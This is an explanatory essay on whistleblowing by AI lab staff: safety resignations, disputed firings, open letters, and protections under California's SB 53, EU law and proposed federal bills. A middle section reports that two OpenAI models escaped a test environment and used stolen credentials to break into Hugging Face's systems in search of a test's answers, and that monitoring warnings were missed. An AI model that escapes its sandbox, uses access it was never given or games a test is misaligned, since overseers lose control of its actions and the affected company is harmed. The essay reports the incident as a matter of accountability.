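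Nobody outside the company knew how many former employees had signed, because the agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he was free to confirm that the terms existed, and reporters at Vox obtained documents that showed how OpenAI had pressed people to accept them. Altman apologised within days. By August 2024 he had announced that OpenAI had removed both the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, according to an article reposted by CapEdge. Kokotajlo kept his shares despite refusing to sign.

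OpenAI's decision to stop holding former staff to the agreements is the clearest reversal in any of the AI cases. The documents made the story hard to deny. OpenAI also gave up very little by reversing, because once everyone knew about the agreements, it gained little from enforcing them and had a lot to lose if recruits believed that it might confiscate their pay.

The effects of the change at OpenAI spread to at least one competitor. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

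### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, asking AI companies to make four commitments.

1. Companies would not use or enforce agreements that stop people criticising them over risks.
2. Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
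3. Current and former employees could discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not punish employees who released confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Eleven of the signers had worked at OpenAI, and two had worked at DeepMind. Only four were still at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. OpenAI had more than 1,000 employees, so less than 0.5% of its staff signed. The organisers seem to have recruited from a small circle of people who worked on safety, so most of the staff probably never had to decide whether to sign.

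OpenAI had already given up the non-disparagement terms. The fourth commitment was much harder to accept, because it would have let employees decide when to release a company's secrets. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misjudge the danger, although the requirement to try other channels first was meant to limit that risk.

Whistleblower Network News reports that other OpenAI employees complained anonymously to the SEC that summer, and that five senators asked Altman about the company's employee agreements and about claims that it had rushed safety tests. The letter's most lasting effect was probably on legislation, since its point that many AI risks are not yet illegal is now the main argument for new protections.

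### The dismissal and departures of early 2026

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. KFGO reports that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

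Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, and that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The timing alone can't settle whether it was, because a senior safety executive objects often, so any dismissal would probably come soon after an objection. It would help to know whether her colleague complained before or after she opposed the product, and whether OpenAI had fired other people over similar complaints.

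Several resignations followed in a single week in February. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot things they would tell almost nobody else, and she feared that the company would come under pressure to exploit this. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig objected that the need for revenue would lead it to break such promises.

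The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" in the world. He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but much of the letter was about issues broader than AI. He made few demands, so managers had little to act on.

Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week. Their departures should not be counted as safety resignations, because their farewells were friendly and Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

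Other departures are hard to classify as either ethical or ordinary career choices, because someone who wants to do careful research and finds that the employer no longer values it has both kinds of reason to leave. TechBriefly (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from 10 current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic. The economist Tom Cunningham had left in September 2025, citing a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promoting the company.

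### Hugging Face and the letter on pacing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

At least two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports this in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), based on a letter by members of Congress that cites the *New York Times*. In its technical report, OpenAI also acknowledges missed warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging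 Face breach* (2026).

The OpenAI case resembles the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol engineers gave managers a specific warning and the managers put the schedule first. Unlike those engineers, the OpenAI employees had months to go to someone else, but there was no obvious outsider whose job was to hear their concerns.

About a week after the disclosure, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, in case a slowdown later became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

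In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a count from the evening of the first day, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

More people signed the pacing letter than worked at OpenAI in November 2023, so the letter supporting Altman was the largest action only as a share of staff. The two are hardly comparable as protests, because the pacing letter asked nothing of the signers' employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so signing was about as safe as a public statement by an employee can be.

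Yet only about 4% of staff at the three companies had signed by the end of the first day. Many of the others had probably not seen the letter, did not work on the most advanced models, or disagreed with it, since fear of managers can't explain most of the missing signatures. The same reasons, rather than fear, must account for some of the missing signatures on riskier petitions.

Critics asked why companies that wanted to slow down did not. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Others argued that China would not wait, or that large labs wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The signers' answer to Sinofsky is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals and barely delays the technology. This argument about displacement is plausible,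 but it also gives every company a reason to carry on.

By August, Congress had held no hearing and issued no subpoena, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI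 development*).

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic had largely avoided this kind of criticism from its own staff before, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

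These replies look like a small example of what Kuran described, where one person's honesty makes it easier for others to say what they already think. But Anthropic's leaders have warned about extinction for years, so Hubinger and Marks may not have been hiding much.

Politicians noticed, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators with very different views on AI backed the same legislation. Within a week, the chief executives of leading labs had also called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

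Coxon was not solely responsible for this, because the hacking incidents had already alarmed the public and contributed to his resignation. He probably made politicians pay attention sooner. Nobody has shown that his departure changed what Anthropic was training.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI had asked the evaluator METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and researchers from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, took part. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who, according to the three, had coined the term "pacing".

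OpenAI said the three fired employees had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. It has not said publicly what the information was.

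The researchers gave different accounts of what managers had told them.

- Korbak said a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

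All three also denied telling *The Information* about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, in which messages were set to disappear. This evidence is ambiguous because people use that setting for security as well as to hide leaks, and it deletes messages that could have cleared the three.

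Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken rules that many colleagues also break, and managers may have enforced the rules only because these employees had become a nuisance. Testing that would require knowing how OpenAI treated other staff who used disappearing messages or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. Without that comparison, the evidence doesn't support confident claims on either side.

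Whoever is right, careful safety staff will talk less to outside evaluators if they can't tell which conversations would get them fired. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said the dismissals were having this effect. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion. An OpenAI research leader replied in a memo to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. They mostly repeated commitments OpenAI had already made, so they were easy to agree to. METR declined to comment.

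On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They also wanted the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. The same day, OpenAI said that its new monitoring tools, when tested on the Hugging Face incident after the fact, flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. Constantin reports no step to reinstate the three.

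### The record at other labs

OpenAI dominates this history, though Google DeepMind has about as many employees. One reason may be that OpenAI made unusually specific safety promises that its staff could hold it to, such as the pledge of 20% of computing power. It also gets more attention from journalists than any other lab.

In the best-known resignation from Google over AI safety, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI rather than to protest against the company, which he said had acted responsibly. More recent public resignations from DeepMind have mostly concerned military contracts. At Meta, the chief scientist signed the pacing letter on the same day that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". This shows open disagreement at the top of the company but is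 little evidence of how other staff feel. xAI was the only major lab conspicuously missing from the signers, as thezvi noted.

Staff at xAI have made few public objections, but they may still have concerns and expect objections to be useless. Alternatively, they might be content, or might have accepted the job because they did not worry about safety in the first place. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey could help distinguish between these explanations if enough people answer it.

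### Why publicity was not enough

| Action | Who took part | Main cost or risk | What changed at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen's disclosures, 2021 | One former employee | Legal action | Paused Instagram for children |
| Letter for Altman, 2023 | Over 90% of OpenAI's staff | Losing the share sale if they failed | Reinstated him and replaced most directors |
| Safety resignations, 2024 | About 14 of 30 | Their jobs | New safety committee |
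| Kokotajlo's refusal, 2024 | One departing employee | Nearly $2 million | Dropped the contract terms |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 people | Retaliation, so six hid their names | No clear change |
| Pacing letter, 2026 | About 4% of three labs' staff | Almost none | Some training pauses, with other causes |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | One, with two colleagues in support | His job | No clear change at Anthropic |

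Coxon reached far more people than Kokotajlo, but Kokotajlo's case produced the clearer change, most likely because his demand was easier to meet. OpenAI could quickly drop a clause from its contracts, while a lab that stopped racing towards superintelligence would be giving up its main business. Kokotajlo's complaint also came with documents and a specific remedy, whereas Coxon's was a judgement about a whole industry.

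The staff letter calling for Altman's return shows that employees can also win a demand that is hard for a company to meet, but only when nearly everyone takes part. Safety staff have never had that level of participation. Another explanation for their failures is that managers resist safety demands in particular, because conceding one would invite others. One test would be a safety demand that was easy to meet and received little publicity. If a lab granted it, that would show that the difficulty of meeting a demand matters more than its publicity or subject.

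### Whether to stay

Employees who think their lab is dangerous have to decide whether they can do more good by staying. One argument for staying is that insiders know things outsiders don't. Only insiders could warn that nobody was properly watching the new models, and METR needed someone like Korbak to explain OpenAI's records. Safety researchers have also developed some of the best methods for controlling today's models, including ways to keep them from helping to make weapons.

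People who stay can also write rules that outlast them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking skills had reached a threshold the company called critical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The threshold was still in place, although the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI broke up the team responsible for such assessments in July. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but agrees that separate leaders now handle different risks.

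The value of staying depends on who would take the job otherwise. Suppose a safety researcher has a 5% chance each year of catching a serious mistake, and her replacement would have a 4% chance. Her staying raises the chance by one percentage point, or by five if nobody would replace her. Labs do hire replacements. OpenAI recruited the head of its preparedness team from Anthropic in February 2026. But OpenAI has also closed safety teams after their leaders left. It dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024 and the AGI readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage resigned. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company disbanded a third, the seven-person mission alignment team, in February 2026, and that its members moved to other teams.

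OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argues that safety staff can shape decisions earlier if they work alongside the people who build the models. Critics reply that a safety team has less power to delay a release if it reports to the head of research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Chen's argument has some force, since a separate team's warnings can go unread. But the executives who dismissed the warnings about monitoring seem to have heard them in time to act on them.

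When worried employees leave, those who remain become a smaller minority. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. Granovetter's model suggests that losing even one employee could prevent a much larger protest. In the example of 100 employees with thresholds from 0 to 99, nobody signs the petition if the one person willing to sign first resigns quietly. If she resigns in public and her colleagues count that as the first act of protest, the person with a threshold of 1 signs, and the rest can follow.

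Safety staff also tend to move to labs that already share their concerns. Leike and Vallone both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff signed the pacing letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's. Some of that gap could exist because the letter's organisers had more friends at Anthropic. But if staff choosing labs that share their concerns explains much of it, the labs that most need internal critics are losing them to Anthropic. The critics still do useful research there, and if they publish it, other labs can adopt it.

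The weakest argument for staying is that a less responsible company will win the race if careful people stop. It may be true, but employees of every lab can believe it about the others and have a financial interest in doing so. Kokotajlo made this point in 2024, and Coxon made a similar one about Anthropic in 2026. An employee could guard against this bias by listing in advance what would make her leave, such as a release after a failed safety test, and showing the list to a friend outside the company.

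On the evidence so far, resignations by safety staff have been more likely to remove critics from OpenAI than to change what the company does. The 2024 departures led OpenAI to form a committee, but there is no public evidence that they delayed a release. Employees who left achieved more when they gave outsiders new information, whether documents, the terms of a secret contract or a warning that colleagues who stayed were willing to confirm. An employee who has nothing new to disclose, and whose managers still listen, probably has more influence by staying. If her managers have stopped listening, staying mainly preserves her access to information, which helps only if she is prepared to report it.

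## What the law and company policies protect at AI companies

American law mostly protects employees who report that their employer has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that no single federal statute covers whistleblowers at private companies, and that the existing statutes cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, which warnings about AI seldom involve. Most states also protect only reports of illegal conduct. Federal civil servants are protected even when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety that breaks no law. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in would probably have had that protection if they had worked for the government.

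### What SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used or plan to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

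The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whom the law defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific and substantial danger even if it is legal, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model does one of three things:

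- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not help most of the Google staff who opposed the Pentagon deal.

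SB 53 lets covered employees take such a report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Companies may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. A contract like the one Kokotajlo refused could therefore no longer stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The law does not protect people who go to the press.

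All other employees rely on an older California law, which protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government or to a manager. SB 53 helps them indirectly by making more conduct illegal. A frontier developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case of a company that misstated its safety test results, any employee could now report the false statement with legal protection.

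This may turn out to be the most useful part of the law, because staff have had more success when they could show that a company had broken a promise. But each company writes its own framework, so it can make vaguer promises that are harder to break.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update an employee who files a report each month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This should make reports more effective, since Near and Miceli expected complaints to succeed more often when they reach powerful people.

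Anonymity may be hard to keep. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that companies can probably work out who made a report, especially if only a few people can use the reporting channel. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the person.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. If a judge thinks there is a 65% chance that the company would have fired her regardless, it would win under the usual more-likely-than-not standard but should lose under this one, which lawyers often put at around 75%. The higher standard matters in cases like Beiermeister's,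 where the company gives another reason for the dismissal and outsiders can't tell whether it is true.

A court can also order the company to keep or reinstate the employee while the case continues. The state's own penalty for retaliation is small by comparison. It is up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

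### The September amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed the bill, amendments limited the special protections to employees in safety roles. The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the change, but the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, would not say.

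Critics argue that the people most likely to notice a problem may now have no protection. Companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but neither SB 53 nor the older law covers those contractors. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways do protect contractors, as well as employees, who report any safety hazard.

The threshold is another problem. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft of the law, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a model would do. This overstates the difficulty a little, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. But an employee may still have to guess whether a flaw would injure 30 people or 60, and hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count at all.

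The law's text plainly lets covered employees report a catastrophic danger before harm occurs, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in describing employees as unprotected until then. Staff outside the narrow definition of a covered employee can still report violations. It is unclear how narrow that definition is. LawAI notes that a court could read it to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who assess catastrophic risks.

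Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more of them would use them unfairly, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The compromise may also have helped the bill avoid a veto, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with much broader protections in 2024. However, nobody has shown that he would have vetoed SB 53 over broader whistleblower protections.

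Others thought even the covered employees had too much protection. *More on SB 53*, a blog post written before the bill passed, called it a "layoff shield", because an employee facing dismissal could make a weak claim and get a court order that stays in force during an appeal. The final text partly addresses this by letting companies dismiss people for conduct unrelated to the claim. But a court would often have to decide what is unrelated, so a company could still find it cheaper to settle.

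### The first year

No employee's report under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how many people have made one, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

In February 2026 an outside watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. An employee with reasonable grounds to believe OpenAI had broken the law could have reported it safely, even if OpenAI turned out to be right.

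In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators.

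The state brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. If it wins, testing practices that many engineers might have thought legal will turn out to have been illegal, and California's older law might have protected anyone who reported them. But few engineers know public nuisance law well enough to rely on it when deciding whether to risk their jobs.

### Europe and Congress

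The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might face retaliation over a report. People can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened its own secure reporting channel in November 2025.

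The EU whistleblower directive still covers only reports of lawbreaking, but EU law prohibits more. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a release that is legal in California could break EU law. However, the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may do little for most staff at the leading labs, who work in the United States or Britain.

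Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken "substantial and specific danger" to require a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has a whistleblower section.

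Congress does not appear to have passed any of these by early December 2026. On 19 November three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, whose text they were still writing. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises safety frameworks and incident reporting but does not mention whistleblowers.

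### Company policies

A company can give employees more protection than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts, and set up an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it. In the policy, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, relies on a general code of conduct that bans retaliation against people who report possible violations of the code or the law.

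Anthropic's and Alphabet's rules mainly cover breaches, so, like most laws, they are poorly suited to cases where a company follows its own policy but an employee thinks the policy is too weak. LawAI warns that staff may avoid a reporting channel run by lawyers who work for the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of the complaint.

Neither the law nor company practice adequately covers outside evaluators. SB 53 does not list organisations like METR among those to whom staff can safely report, and it does not protect the evaluators either. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, a written rule on what staff may tell each evaluator would be more useful than a general promise of openness. It would also make it easier to tell a real breach of confidentiality from a pretext for dismissal.

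SB 53 does not require companies to publish how often staff use their internal reporting channels. Such figures would be hard to interpret unless companies also published how many of their staff had a serious concern.

### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose an engineer in California writes the code that serves a large developer's models to customers. She believes a new model's safeguards are so weak that the model could carry out a devastating cyberattack by itself. The company has described the risk honestly and followed its framework, so the release is legal. She is probably not a covered employee, though a court might disagree.

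The table shows whether California law would protect her from retaliation, and how the answer changes if she has good reason to believe the company skipped a test its framework requires.

| What she does | If the release is legal | If the company skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager | No | Yes |
| Uses the anonymous channel | No, and she may not have access | Probably, if she has access |
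| Tells the Attorney General | No | Yes |
| Tells an outside evaluator | No | No |
| Tells a journalist | No | No |

Her best option may be to find a colleague on the safety team who shares her concern. If he has reasonable cause to believe that the attack could do more than $1 billion of damage, he can report the danger with protection. But telling him is risky for her unless he has authority over her and the company has broken a law.

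New York law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Grassley's bill would give employees at AI companies similar protection nationwide.

### Whether protection changes behaviour

Evidence that legal protection makes people speak up is weak. Near, Dworkin and Miceli compared American states, and Dyck and colleagues studied fraud after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but neither group found much benefit. State laws modelled on the False Claims Act seem to have reduced fraud, but they offer rewards as well as protection.

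Reliable payments to people who lose their jobs may encourage whistleblowing more than a right to sue does. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees became more likely to blow the whistle on unsafe workplaces when states increased unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from dismissal. This supports the prediction that people are more likely to act when the personal cost (K) falls. But unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of what an AI researcher stands to lose.

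A legal right might do little to encourage an employee to speak up if she doubts she would win in court. The hypothetical engineer from the decision inequality valued objecting at $25,000 but kept quiet because the expected cost was $30,000. If she thinks she would have a 40% chance of winning full compensation in court, her expected cost falls to $18,000 and she speaks up. At 10%, it is $27,000 and she stays silent. An employee who can't tell whether SB 53 covers her will probably be closer to the second case.

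Protecting employees who report concerns also does nothing to make their reports effective. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency services office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change. A covered employee could therefore report a danger that breaks no law and keep her job, but the company could still go ahead with the release.

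SB 53 could provide a better test because it protects some employees at a company more than others. If the law works, covered employees should become more likely to report serious concerns after January 2026, and their uncovered colleagues' behavior should change less. The Attorney General's totals will count only reports, so a survey would have to ask both groups what they saw and what they did about it.

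### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could save months of work by learning how a lab trained its best model. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued California over a different law, which requires companies to reveal their training data, and argued that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Some secrets also protect the public. Details of an unfixed security flaw could help thieves steal a model, and a full report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one.

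Even a company with very sensible staff could suffer a harmful leak, because the risk grows with the number of employees. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance per year of wrongly deciding that the public needs to see a dangerous document. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases something that year is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Candour inside the company is also at risk. *More on SB 53* predicts that quarterly reports to the board will give lawyers material for lawsuits against the company, and that managers will therefore concentrate on protecting themselves. Facebook closed its internal safety discussions after Haugen's disclosures, which suggests that companies do respond to exposure by sharing less.

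These are strong arguments against protecting every public disclosure, but much weaker ones against protecting confidential reports to the government. A mistaken report to a regulator takes up some of the company's time, but nobody can take back a published secret. SB 53 already keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires officials to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. Extending its protection to every employee and contractor would increase the number of people who can report, but they would report to the same officials under the same rules. Companies would have to trust the state to keep their secrets and to have enough experts to recognise a false alarm.
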